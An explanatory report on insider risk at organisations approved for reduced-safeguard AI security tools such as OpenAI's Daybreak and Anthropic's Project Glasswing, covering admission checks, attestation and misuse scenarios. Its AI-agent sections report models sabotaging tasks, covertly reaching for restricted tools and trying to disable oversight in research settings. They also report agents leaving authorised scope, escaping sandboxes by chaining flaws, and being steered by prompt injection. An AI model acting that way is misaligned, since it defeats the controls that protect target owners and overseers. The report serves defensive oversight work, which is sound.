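# Insider risk in organisations approved to use restricted AI security tools, and how their oversight could be verified

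## What is trusted access, and who counts as an insider?

Trusted access is an arrangement in which an AI developer gives vetted users capabilities that it withholds from the public. In computer security, this means a language model that finds software flaws, writes code to exploit them, and refuses far fewer requests than the public version. OpenAI announced a pilot in February 2026 in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, and Anthropic runs a comparable programme. Approved organisations are the companies, agencies and nonprofits that a developer admits.

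The developer chooses which organisation gets access, and the organisation then decides who uses the tool, on which targets and under what supervision. Outsiders seldom check those decisions. Insider risk is the risk that an employee, contractor or supplier of an approved organisation may use the tool, or what it has found, in a way that neither the developer nor the target's owner would have agreed to.

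### Finding flaws for repair and for attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that lets someone do what the owner never intended. An exploit is the code or sequence of steps that takes advantage of the flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. One flaw is often not enough for an attacker to reach their goal, so attackers combine several into an exploit chain.

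*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) gives an example. OpenAI's researchers used a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to investigate V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model found that V8's compiler wrongly skipped a safety check when converting values to integers, which could let an attacker read or overwrite memory belonging to other objects. V8 contains such damage in an isolated region of memory called a sandbox. Escaping the sandbox generally takes a second vulnerability, which the model also found. The researchers confirmed the findings and reported them to Google, which issued a fix.

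A thief would have wanted the same work done in the same order, up to the report to Google. Defenders usually have to write exploits too, because a large program yields more suspected flaws than anyone has time to repair, and a working exploit is the best evidence that a given flaw matters. When OpenAI tests how well its models find zero-days, it asks them for demonstration exploits with the greatest possible impact and grades how accurately they judge the severity of the flaws they find.

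People in the field call this overlap dual use, and it is only partial. *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* lists ransomware development and the bulk copying of other people's data among the activities that almost always serve malicious ends. Anthropic blocks these, and defenders cannot get them unblocked through the ordinary application route. Exploiting vulnerabilities and building offensive tools fall under "high risk dual use", which Anthropic blocks by default but may open to defenders who apply.

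Where legitimate security work and attacks use the same techniques, permission distinguishes them. A penetration test is an attack that the owner of a system has ordered, to learn what a real attacker could do. The owner sets an authorised scope, meaning the systems and actions that the tester may touch. The same actions against a system outside that scope are an intrusion. Under its rules, OpenAI treats a dual-use activity as abuse if the user acts with malicious intent, without proper authorisation or beyond the authorisation they have. Neither intent nor authorisation is visible in the code. OpenAI gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which reads the same whether or not the code belongs to the user.

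### Refusals and filters

Two layers stop a public model from helping with such requests. First, the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests; OpenAI gives credential theft as an example. Second, separate programs, called classifiers or filters, screen traffic for signs of suspicious security work, and the system can block a request before the user gets an answer.

A developer can switch a filter off for one customer and leave it on for another, while both use the same model. A trained refusal is part of the model itself, so weakening it usually takes more training. For one group of approved users, OpenAI removed the filters around its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that the model still refused some requests, such as attacking a production system (one in live use) as part of a penetration test. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less.

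OpenAI measured the effect on an internal set of advanced requests, including ones to build exploit chains, bypass logins and gain more rights on a machine than the user should have. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% with them off. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for the previous specialised model. In one published example, GPT-5.6-Cyber was the only one of four configurations that began to help with a request for a macOS tool that bypasses the system's password prompts and decrypts Chrome's stored cookies.

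So the obstacle to requests of this kind was almost entirely the model's training rather than the filters. But the half-point gap shouldn't be taken as everything approved users gain when the filters are removed, because OpenAI chose the hardest category for its test and says the filters also block more ordinary, legitimate defensive work.

In its September system card, Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 as a model for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with more permissive safeguards for vetted users. The term "reduced safeguards" covers all of these configurations, whichever layer the developer has relaxed, and does not mean that all safeguards are off. OpenAI states that some safeguards and refusals still apply to approved users, and that approval does not permit them to test systems they neither own nor have authority to test.

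In its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI says it does not expect its identity and use-case checks to prevent all misuse. The public model would probably refuse an analyst who asked it for a break-in tool. Without that refusal, preventing the analyst from breaking into a stranger's server depends heavily on the judgement of whoever gave the analyst access.

### One firm, forty analysts

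A hypothetical security firm has 40 analysts and tests clients' systems. An administrator applies to an AI developer on the firm's behalf, describes its work and supplies details the developer can use to check who is applying. The developer's approval is the first step of trust, but it does not yet change anything for the analysts. OpenAI leaves reduced refusals off by default after approval, and the firm's administrators turn them on for particular users, groups or projects. Anthropic likewise takes one application per organisation and lets administrators designate which seats get access.

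Suppose the firm turns on access for 12 of the 40. This is the second step, and the developer's contract leaves most of it to the firm. *Mohon Trusted Access for Cyber*, the Malay edition of OpenAI's application form, includes terms in English that restrict access to the customer's own personnel with a "valid need" and make the customer responsible for everything that happens under the approved credentials. The terms refer to user accounts that OpenAI has approved, so the developer may well hold a list of names. But the firm decides who has a valid need, and what the need is for.

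Suppose each of the 12 analysts handles two client jobs a month. Over a year, the developer has made one decision about the firm, while the firm has made 12 about people and 288 about which systems are in scope for which job. Internal oversight is the firm's control over who uses the tool, what they use it on, and how that use is recorded and reviewed. The developer's approval of the firm doesn't show whether this oversight is excellent or consists of records that nobody checks.

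### Who counts as an insider

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider broadly in *Defining Insider Threats*, as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. The threat is that an insider will use that access or knowledge to harm the organisation, intentionally or not.

NPSA, Britain's authority on personnel security, came to a similar view in May 2023, when it changed its definition of an insider. The old definition covered someone who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. NPSA removed the exploitation requirement because its research showed that people also cause harm unintentionally, and because it thought the old wording failed to distinguish everyone who has access from the few who become dangerous. It now uses "insider threat" only for those few, and "insider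 risk" for the likelihood and impact of harm from an insider's action or inaction.

Paul Martin of Coventry University and Sarah Mercer of the Alan Turing Institute object that the new wording makes everybody an insider. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) instead defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. That definition may be better for judging someone after the fact, but the broad one is more useful for trusted access, because the firm has to decide about 40 analysts before any of them has betrayed its trust.

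However, the official definitions from CISA and NPSA both concern harm to the insider's own organisation. An analyst who uses the firm's tool to attack someone else's network harms that network's owner first, and could even benefit the firm, for instance by stealing a competitor's secrets. Martin and Mercer's wording fits this case better because it doesn't specify a victim.

In the invented firm, insider risk could take four forms. An analyst with debts might find a zero-day during a client job and sell it. This is a malicious insider, who according to CISA acts for personal gain or out of a grievance, sometimes with outside criminals who recruited them. Another analyst might mistype an address range, causing the tool to attack a hospital that isn't a client overnight. CISA would call that an accident and reserves the word "negligence" for people who know the rules and ignore them, though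 the harm to the hospital is the same either way.

In the third case, a criminal tricks an analyst out of a password and logs in under that analyst's name. The criminal is technically an outsider, and CISA's list of insider types has no separate entry for stolen accounts, but practitioners tend to add one. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) quotes Morey Haber of the security vendor BeyondTrust, who divides incidents into malicious, negligent and compromised. In the same article, Rex Booth of SailPoint, another vendor, explains that compromised accounts belong in the list because, when the credentials are legitimate, it is very hard to tell a malicious insider from one who made a mistake or from a thief.

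In the last form, the firm gives an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks on its own using tools and accounts) an analyst's credentials and a list of systems to test. The agent finds a route from a listed system to an unlisted one and follows it, without any person making a mistake at the time.

### Is an AI agent an insider?

Martin and Mercer think an AI system can be an insider, since their definition works for AI if "person" is replaced with "entity". Matteo Pistillo and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, make a longer argument with two co-authors in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026). They argue that an insider has authorised access and takes actions that can do damage, intentionally or not. AI models in US government agencies already have such access, and in research settings models have sabotaged tasks, covertly reached for restricted tools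 and tried to disable the oversight on them. The paper concludes that the risk is "functionally indistinguishable" from the human one, while most of the official definitions still refer to a person.

They concede that behaviour in contrived tests may not recur in real use. Martin and Mercer go further, saying that three of the four examples of AI misconduct they collect can be explained without any intention to deceive. This barely weakens the case for classifying AI agents as insiders, because CISA and NPSA already count unintentional harm. An agent can therefore fit the definition without intending anything, provided one accepts replacing "person" with "entity".

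The insider analogy is less useful for choosing remedies. Much of personnel security relies on background checks, managers noticing grievances, and fear of dismissal or prison, none of which applies to an AI agent. The measures that do apply are those Pistillo and colleagues recommend: adversarial testing, continuous monitoring, and controls that hold even when the first two fail. Calling the agent an insider also shouldn't excuse anyone else. Under OpenAI's terms, the firm is responsible for whatever happens under its credentials, whoever or whatever was using them.

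Official guidance has so far treated insider threats and AI agents separately. CISA revised its insider threat guide on September 9, and the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. SecureWorld's article calls the omission of agents a gap, though much of the pressure to fill it comes from companies that sell products to do so. In October, CISA, NIST and the NSA listed ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents with rogue AI agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

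### Signatures, audits and attestation

The programme documents offer attestations as a way for outsiders to know whether a firm's oversight works, but the word has more than one meaning. OpenAI lists "legal attestations" among its access controls, and Anthropic asks applicants for an attestation to the security controls that their tier requires. In security engineering, an attestation is a statement that a machine signs about itself, but in these forms it appears to be a promise from the applicant.

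Suppose a firm must have a client's letter of permission before any analyst uses the tool, and must log every session. Under self-certification, a director signs a statement that the firm does both. Whoever signs OpenAI's form, for example, declares that the answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge after reasonable inquiry. A false answer is a material breach of contract, and the usual caps on the customer's liability do not apply. But the director may sincerely believe the statement even though it is no longer true, because nobody has checked.

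An independent audit is carried out by someone who neither runs the firm's controls nor depends on them. For example, an auditor might draw 50 sessions from the log, ask for the client's letter authorising each one, and receive only 47. The developer would then learn that three sessions had no letter, which the firm's director may not have known. The audit is still only as reliable as the log. If analysts have been using the tool through a machine that records nothing, the sample can't include their sessions.

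Technical attestation could narrow that gap. A security chip in the firm's server computes a fingerprint of the software as it loads and signs it with a key that stays inside the chip. An outsider who knows the right fingerprint can then confirm that the approved logging program started, unaltered, on that machine. If the developer accepts requests only from machines that pass this test, the unrecorded route closes. The chip would not help with the three missing letters or reveal whether one of the other 47 was forged. Verified oversight is internal oversight that an audit, technical attestation or both have confirmed.

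## What do approved organisations receive, and how are they admitted?

OpenAI and Anthropic changed their programmes several times during 2026, usually by adding a stronger model and another round of approval. OpenAI publishes much of its admission procedure, including which menu an administrator uses to switch on access. Anthropic has named its most prominent partners but says little in its announcements about what they had to prove.

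### From one pilot to two tiers

In December 2025 OpenAI was preparing a trusted access programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. The score of OpenAI's models on capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into deliberately weak systems, had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. The company warned that some upcoming models might be able to help with complex intrusions or write zero-day exploits. The programme's pilot opened in February 2026.

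By May the programme had three levels. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a known flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. When a user asked the public GPT-5.5 for a working exploit, the filter around the model blocked the request or the model offered something harmless, such as a version scanner. GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to test it on, but declined a follow-up request to run a command on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, then in limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure, wrote a program for attacking the live site and tested it on the practice server.

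The programme is now called Daybreak Access, and OpenAI divided it into two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue relaxes the filters around general-purpose models, for work such as code review, malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained specifically for security work, for customers who research vulnerabilities, build exploits or run penetration tests. Approval for Blue does not give access to Red.

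The difference between the tiers has changed since then. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a guide for customers' administrators, the general-purpose models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna refuse less under Blue. Five other general-purpose models refuse less only under Red: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Blue customers who use these five get the same safeguards as the public. OpenAI intends to reduce refusals on Astra under Blue too.

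Some security researchers complain that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage because attackers can download open-weight models and remove the guardrails, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. If they are right, more defenders will apply for Red, and OpenAI will either turn away people with legitimate work or give its most permissive configuration to many more organisations.

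### What the completion rates measure

OpenAI justified the Red tier partly by reporting that GPT-5.6-Cyber had a completion rate of 95.0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 2.0% even under Blue. These rates come from an internal test, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, which measures how often a model responds to a request.

As described, the test measures whether a model complies with requests, so a model could score well by agreeing to everything and writing exploits that fail. OpenAI's announcement includes a few sample prompts but not the number of requests or the rules for grading the answers.

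The low figures are easy to misread because OpenAI drew the requests from the hardest category, while TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes them as the kind that defenders usually make when they analyse code or look for vulnerabilities. TechRadar says it could not verify the rates independently.

The two August models differed much less in OpenAI's tests of skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on ExploitGym, in which a model must turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. GPT-5.6 Sol under Blue did better on ExploitBench, a harder exercise that leaves more of the target's defences on, within the standard limit of 300 turns. It also beat GPT-5.6-Cyber on a test that combines finding vulnerabilities with reporting them, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter and less detailed reports. An analyst who moved from Blue to Red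 in August therefore got a model that was far more likely to comply with requests and somewhat better at some tasks.

### GPT-6 Cyber

That changed on November 5, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra with further training in security work. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, against 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed*. OpenAI reports that it beats Astra on most security tasks even where Astra does not refuse, so a customer with this model gets more skill as well as fewer refusals.

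OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, which is its scheme for grading dangerous capabilities. GPT-5.6-Cyber was rated High, one level lower. OpenAI had already announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published three days before GPT-5.6-Cyber came out, that it could no longer rule out a Critical rating for Astra.

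Most of the evidence for the model's ability comes from OpenAI. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 new Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classified as high severity, and Mozilla has released fixes for many of them. They also developed working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that 588 of these were previously unknown and that outsiders have verified little so far. Mozilla's severity ratings and fixes make the Firefox claim considerably easier to believe than the benchmark scores.

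OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance*, adds that the training aimed to make it more cautious about what the user intends. In one test, OpenAI placed a vulnerable service outside the authorised scope to see whether the model would exploit it. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went outside the scope in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber never did so when given the instructions.

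This is a large improvement in keeping an agent to its list of targets, but it is less reassuring about misuse by people. The test used an accurate list and placed the tempting targets outside it. An analyst who wants to break into a stranger's server can add that server to the list, and a model that respects the list will then attack it. OpenAI has added checks on whether the model's behaviour fits the user's authorisation, but any such check still needs reliable information about which systems the user may target.

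OpenAI also recommends that customers run the model in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. In OpenAI's controlled tests, however, agents that used GPT-6 Cyber together with the company's other models broke out of virtual machines by chaining several flaws, and could then run their own code on the computers underneath. OpenAI used the results to patch software and tighten its network restrictions, but customers with ordinary sandboxes may not have made similar changes.

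At launch, only selected Red customers could use GPT-6 Cyber, with the rest to follow over the coming weeks. In its onboarding guide, OpenAI still requires approval for this model on top of approval for Red. Early users include security teams at Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, which have large security departments. The next customers may not, because OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme that subsidises access for government agencies and essential-service providers with limited resources. A water company that can't pay for the tool needs this help, but it is also unlikely to have a spare engineer to review what the tool's users are doing.

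### Using the tool on clients' behalf

Most approved organisations may use Daybreak only internally. OpenAI defines internal use as work by the customer's own authorised team and excludes "externally offered security services". The security firm with 40 analysts, which sells tests to clients, would therefore need a different arrangement, even if every client had signed a letter of permission.

In June, OpenAI launched the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, which lets vetted security vendors use its cyber models in the products and services they sell, Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported. By August, those vendors included Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

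Partners can build the model into a product that returns a limited set of results, or use it themselves in a service for the client. In a service, OpenAI expects the partner's trained staff to stay "hands-on-keyboard" and the client to receive only the outcome. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* says that access to the models stays with the partner. To join, companies submit an interest form, and OpenAI contacts those whose planned work seems a good fit.

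The advantage of keeping the model with the partner is that OpenAI deals with one trained organisation instead of hundreds of clients it has never assessed. But this also concentrates access, because the partner's analysts work on many companies' networks. The partner itself agrees the boundaries of each engagement with the client. OpenAI says the safeguards for these engagements "can include" identity verification, defined scopes, logging, monitoring and human oversight, depending on the work. This wording doesn't specify which safeguards a particular engagement must have.

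### Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic began with a smaller group when it announced Project Glasswing in April 2026. The project lets organisations responsible for important software use Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model whose coding ability also makes it good at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations also received access. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks are also in OpenAI's partner programme, so staff at these three companies may be able to use both developers' restricted models.

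Partners pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produces, though Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits. They can access the model through Anthropic or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

In June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first group had by then found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. The new organisations include power, water and healthcare organisations, as well as vendors whose code many others rely on. Anthropic estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

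This selects organisations by how much they have to protect, which is little evidence of how well they supervise their staff. Anthropic does require each new partner to meet "our security requirements" before gaining access, but neither the June announcement nor the project page lists them. They might include strict rules about who may use the model and how the partner records that use, or they might cover only the security of the partner's network.

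The Cyber Verification Program, the Anthropic application route described earlier, is more open. In June, Anthropic planned to expand the programme so that many more organisations could use Mythos-class capabilities for specific defensive tasks. It wrote at the time that it did not have safeguards robust enough to release such capabilities generally, and that it knew of no other developer that did. By September, it had introduced Mythos 5.1, the configuration for vetted users mentioned earlier.

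Anthropic expects that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need the most advanced security tools. It could plausibly get to know 50 partners, and perhaps 200, by working closely with them. At a thousand times that number, admission has to rely on forms and automated checks. OpenAI's procedure suggests how this might work.

### How an organisation gets into Daybreak

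Suppose a bank's security team wants to attack the bank's own systems before criminals do. The bank first fills in OpenAI's intake form. OpenAI asks whether the applicant is a government entity or works for one, and requires it to be willing to answer further questions before and after it gets access. In a June overview of the programme, OpenAI said it might ask applicants about their security capabilities, their planned defensive work and the OpenAI account they would use. It weighed identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the security of others. OpenAI did not list staff supervision separately, though a question about security capabilities could touch on it.

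Next, Persona, an identity-verification company, emails the bank's contact to complete a "Know Your Business" check. Such checks generally establish that a company legally exists and who owns or controls it. OpenAI then does its own eligibility and suitability checks and decides whether the bank qualifies for Blue, Red or both. If the bank qualifies, it receives a confirmation that lists the approved models, the people who may use them and the accounts those people may use.

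As at the security firm, the reduced refusals are still off at this point, and OpenAI's guide gives the bank's administrators two ways to switch them on:

- For people who sign in to ChatGPT or to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a workspace owner assigns a role that includes Blue or Red. The change takes about ten minutes.
- For software that sends requests to the models through OpenAI's API, an owner of the bank's API organisation enables a project, a subdivision of the account with its own access keys. A project's own manager cannot do this, and the default project that comes with the account is not eligible.

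Individual users still have to request the reduced safeguards. In Codex they turn on a Daybreak switch, and a program has to include a particular setting in its request. Otherwise, the standard safeguards apply. This keeps an analyst who uses the same account for ordinary programming from getting the permissive version by accident, but it doesn't stop a user who wants it.

OpenAI then suggests a trial in which the bank asks the model for a demonstration exploit of the React flaw from May and runs it only on a local machine. It also advises the bank to name who will run the first real task and who will review it. OpenAI wants humans to stay involved in high-impact findings and repairs, but the bank largely decides how to arrange the review after that first task.

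### Names, networks and keys

OpenAI has some say over who uses the tool. The confirmation identifies approved users, and OpenAI lists a mismatch between the approved user list and the organisation's set-up as a common reason for missing access. But the workspace owner assigns the roles, and OpenAI does not explain in its guides how it would respond if the owner gave a role to someone not on the original list. It therefore seems that OpenAI approves the list but the workspace owner controls it from day to day.

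The API route is looser still. A key belongs to a project, and the project's "approved users or services" share its access. If four engineers and an automated scanner all use one key, the key by itself identifies only the project, not which of the five sent a given request. As part of its internal oversight, the bank could issue separate keys or keep its own record of who used what.

Red customers must enable and enforce single sign-on, which lets employees log in once through their employer's system and reach other services from there. Its main benefit here is that when an employee leaves, the bank can cut off their access in one place. For GPT-6 Cyber, API requests must also, by default, come from internet addresses the customer has registered in advance. This would stop a thief who copies a key and tries it from home, but not an employee working inside the bank.

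These measures are well suited to dealing with a compromised insider, whose account a criminal has taken over. They do very little against a malicious insider with a valid account and an approved network address, although enforced single sign-on should at least link the login to a name.

Customers can also reach Daybreak through Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock. They still need OpenAI's approval, but their own access policies within Amazon's system then determine who can use the models, according to *Accelerate cyber defense with OpenAI and AWS* (2026), HKU SPACE's repost of Amazon's announcement. Amazon's CloudTrail service logs the access. This may be the simplest route for an employer with well-kept policies, since it can manage the security tool along with everything else it runs there, but any careless policies would also apply to the tool.

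### Individuals face a stricter login check

Freelance researchers go through a different procedure, which, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, includes a government identity document, a know-your-customer check (the identity check banks use for new clients) and signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Persona also runs this check.

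The researcher also needs a paid plan, OpenAI's Advanced Account Security setting and a physical security key. The key is a small device that holds a login credential and will not release it to a fake website, which makes the login hard to steal by phishing. OpenAI checks the key during registration, when it has to send a signed message identifying its model. A passkey on a phone or in a password manager does not count, and two models made by TrustKey are currently ineligible.

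OpenAI tightened these rules in stages. In May it announced that individuals using its most capable and permissive models would need Advanced Account Security from June 1. In August it announced that all individual Daybreak accounts would need a hardware key from September 1, but it later gave existing users until October 1. Anyone who turns the setting off or no longer has a qualifying key registered can lose access and has to reapply.

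OpenAI's May announcement gave organisations an easier option: they could, "as an alternative", attest that their single sign-on includes phishing-resistant authentication. The report that an organisation could simply declare this is therefore correct, at least under the rules at that time. The November onboarding guide requires enforced single sign-on for Red but mentions neither hardware keys nor phishing resistance. Single sign-on can use a password and a texted code, both of which a criminal can phish. OpenAI may still collect the declaration as one of its "legal attestations".

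OpenAI checks the physical key of a person working alone, while a company with hundreds of analysts could meet the equivalent requirement with a statement. Organisations have a separate route for practical reasons. Advanced Account Security doesn't work on accounts that an enterprise manages, and many large companies already issue hardware keys through their own login systems, where OpenAI's registration check would not cover them. Organisations also go through a business check that individuals don't. But none of this shows how a particular analyst logs in, and a stolen account at a Red customer could be worth more to a criminal than a freelancer's Blue account.

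### The fault in individual verification

OpenAI's own checks have failed too. By mid-November it had corrected what it called a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts involved. OpenAI said the error was its own, apologised, and told the affected users to reapply under current requirements, without guaranteeing that they would regain access.

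OpenAI did not say how many accounts the fault affected, how long it lasted or what caused it. The most likely explanation is that some people gained access without a complete check, since a fault that only kept people out would have given OpenAI no reason to remove anyone. However, OpenAI may have removed accounts as a precaution, and OpenAI does not suggest that anyone misused them.

Users can do little to contest a decision. In August, OpenAI did not let users retry or appeal a failed verification. By November, some applicants could try again, but support staff still could not overrule the result.

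OpenAI could trace the affected accounts because it ran the process. If the bank's workspace owner gives the Red role to the wrong analyst, however, OpenAI may be able to see the assignment but has no obvious way of knowing that the bank should not have made it.

By late November 2026, the main routes looked like this:

| Programme | Capability | Admission check | Who controls the user list |
|---|---|---|---|
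| Daybreak Blue, individual account | General-purpose models that refuse less, such as GPT-6 Sol | Government ID, customer check through Persona, paid plan, hardware key whose model OpenAI can verify | OpenAI, account by account |
| Daybreak Blue, organisation | The same models as for individuals | Intake form, business check through Persona, OpenAI's eligibility decision | OpenAI approves users; the customer's owners assign roles and enable projects |
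| Daybreak Red, organisation | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and reduced refusals on Astra and newer general models | As for Blue, plus separate approval and enforced single sign-on | As for Blue |
| GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI's strongest security model, with a Critical rating | Red approval plus approval for this model; registered network addresses for the API by default | As for Blue |
| Daybreak through Amazon Bedrock | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber at the August launch | OpenAI's approval | The customer, through its Amazon access policies |
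| Daybreak Cyber Partner Program | Daybreak models inside security products and services | Interest form and OpenAI's review of the planned work | The partner's staff use the models; clients get no direct access |
| Project Glasswing | Claude Mythos Preview | Selection by Anthropic; security requirements that its announcements do not list | Not stated in the announcements |
| Cyber Verification Program | Claude with some security blocks lifted; Anthropic planned to add Mythos-class capabilities | One application per organisation, with an attestation to security controls | The customer's administrators, who designate seats |

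## How can approved access be misused from inside?

Once a developer has approved an organisation, someone inside it can misuse the tool without bypassing any of the developer's checks, because the analyst, account or agent already has permission to use it.

### An analyst picks the wrong target

Suppose one of the 12 analysts with access at the hypothetical security firm resents a former employer and uses the tool to attack that company's servers. The analyst uses their own account, and the firm's administrator had legitimately reduced the tool's safeguards. The former employer may lose data or have to shut systems down, and the security firm has to answer for an intrusion it did not order.

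The model's safeguards may do little to prevent this. On October 6, Anthropic split its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis, Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing, and Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards. Existing Glasswing members will move to Specialized Access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that on 50 tasks from the CyScenarioBench benchmark, the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked 46 under Defense Access and none under Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 of the tasks, as many as it did without safeguards. The safeguards might still react to clear signs that a target is off limits, but the firm shouldn't rely on that.

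Anthropic lets individuals apply only for Defense Access. Someone who wants the more permissive tiers therefore has to work for an organisation that has them, or steal an account from one.

The firm can have someone other than the analyst enter each client's network addresses, and send the tool's traffic through a gateway that blocks traffic to any other address. This would also stop an analyst who mistypes an address range from testing the wrong network. Finding misuse would require checking the gateway's log for mismatches with the clients' letters of permission, because the log alone would look like ordinary testing. But research on a downloaded copy of a program doesn't touch anyone else's network, so for that work the firm needs a reviewer who knows which products the analyst is supposed to be studying.

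### Accounts in the wrong hands

Approved staff may share their access without meaning any harm. An analyst might lend a login to a contractor who joins a project that is behind schedule, or send an API key to a client who wants to repeat a test. Someone whom neither the firm nor the developer has checked can then use the tool, and the firm's records attribute that person's work to the analyst. Personal accounts with hardware keys make logins harder to lend, and a fast official process for adding contractors makes lending less tempting. Sharing tends to show up as an account being used in two places at once, or while its owner is on leave.

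Access can also outlast the reason for it. An analyst may move to the sales team but keep access to the tool, or a client job may end without anyone revoking its API key. The former analyst, or anyone who finds the key in an old script, can then use the tool without client work to justify it. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) call this access persistence in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. The paper is about outside evaluators who test AI companies' closed models, but its remedies also fit here. It recommends credentials that expire automatically, a checklist for when work ends, and a search for dormant accounts. The firm can find lingering access by comparing its current staff and jobs with the accounts and keys that still work. Single sign-on helps when people leave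 the company, but not when they move to another team.

A criminal who steals an analyst's account can use the AI tool with the same reduced safeguards as the analyst, and may also be able to read saved sessions in which the analyst discussed clients' weaknesses. Hurel and colleagues recommend assessing an organisation's security before giving it access, using multifactor authentication and hardware keys, and giving each account only the rights it needs. Logins from an unfamiliar device or IP address are the usual sign of a stolen account.

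Investigators need a record of the prompts and responses to work out what the thief did. In July, Anthropic required customers in the Cyber Verification Program to have data retention on, so a customer with zero data retention had to set up a separate workspace for work under the program.

### An agent without enforced limits

The agent described earlier follows a route from a listed system to an unlisted one. If its only limit is a written instruction, it could reach one of the client's suppliers overnight. The supplier never agreed to be tested, and its systems may fail before anyone at the firm is awake.

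An outsider could also steer the agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads while it works.

Safety instructions reduce the risk but don't enforce anything. At the rates OpenAI measured in its scope test without safety instructions, a firm with 1,000 such runs a month would expect about 8 breaches a year with GPT-6 Cyber and about 660 with GPT-5.6-Cyber. Ordinary jobs should produce fewer, because OpenAI designed the test to tempt the model out of scope. With the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber's rate fell to zero, but that test result doesn't rule out breaches in real use.

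The firm can restrict the agent with network rules it can't change, credentials that work only on the listed systems, and a time limit. The firm should also give the agent its own identity and store the log of its commands and connections where the agent can't write to it. Otherwise a reviewer may be unable to tell the agent's actions from the analyst's.

### Theft of findings

An insider can steal security findings without using the model, because the results approved users got from it are already in a bug tracker, shared folder or inbox. A good report describes the flaw, rates its severity and includes a working exploit. Copying a report sends no request to the model, so the developer's refusals, filters and login checks don't apply, and the developer has no model activity to monitor.

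The harm from insider misuse can spread far beyond one network. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, describes a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. Claude Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that would have let an attacker forge certificates, for instance to run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The flaw now has a patch, but if an insider had sold the exploit first, the buyer could have attacked companies with no connection to the insider's employer.

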